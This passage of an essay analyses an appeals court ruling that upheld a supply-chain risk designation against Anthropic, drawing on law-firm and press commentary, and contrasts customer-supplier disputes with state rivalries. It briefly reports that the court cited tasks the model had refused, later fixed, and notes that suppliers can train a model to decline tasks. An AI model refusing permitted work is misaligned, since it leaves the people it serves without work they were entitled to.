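The appeals court agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's public statements and that the designation had harmed the company, but it saw no causal link between the statements and the harm. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, sets out the rest of the court's reasoning. The law covers a supplier that might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the manipulation has to be malicious. The court disagreed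 and found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates to it.

The majority also cited tasks that the model had refused, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. It excused the government's haste because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The law firm finds parts of this unconvincing. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery, and it kept using that version after the designation.

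National Law Review points out that the ruling lets the government use a power usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against an American company whose restrictions hinder it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills would now also count as a supply-chain risk.

The two rulings rest on different laws, so both can stand, and the government needed to win only one to keep restrictions on contractors in force. By mid-November Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Such requests rarely succeed, but the law firm thinks this one has a better chance than most because one judge dissented and the California court had found the opposite motive.

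### How a customer differs from a rival

Rivals often want the same thing, so one gains what the other loses, whereas a customer and a supplier both gain from a deal and argue about its terms. Either the customer or the supplier can normally end the dispute by walking away. The Pentagon could buy another model and Anthropic could sell to someone else, but West Berlin's defenders could not walk away without giving up the city.

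A supplier also controls access to what it sells, at least until delivery. It can defend a usage limit without making threats, by refusing to sign the contract or training the model to decline the task. But Anthropic's contracts wouldn't stop a rival AI company from training a more dangerous model of its own.

Unlike an ordinary customer, the Pentagon could escalate well beyond ending its contract, because the government could use its legal powers to harm Anthropic's business with others. The legal system also let Anthropic fight back without escalating. It could ask a judge to undo the punishment, and a judge in California did. States that dispute a red line have no court that can reliably order either of them to stop.
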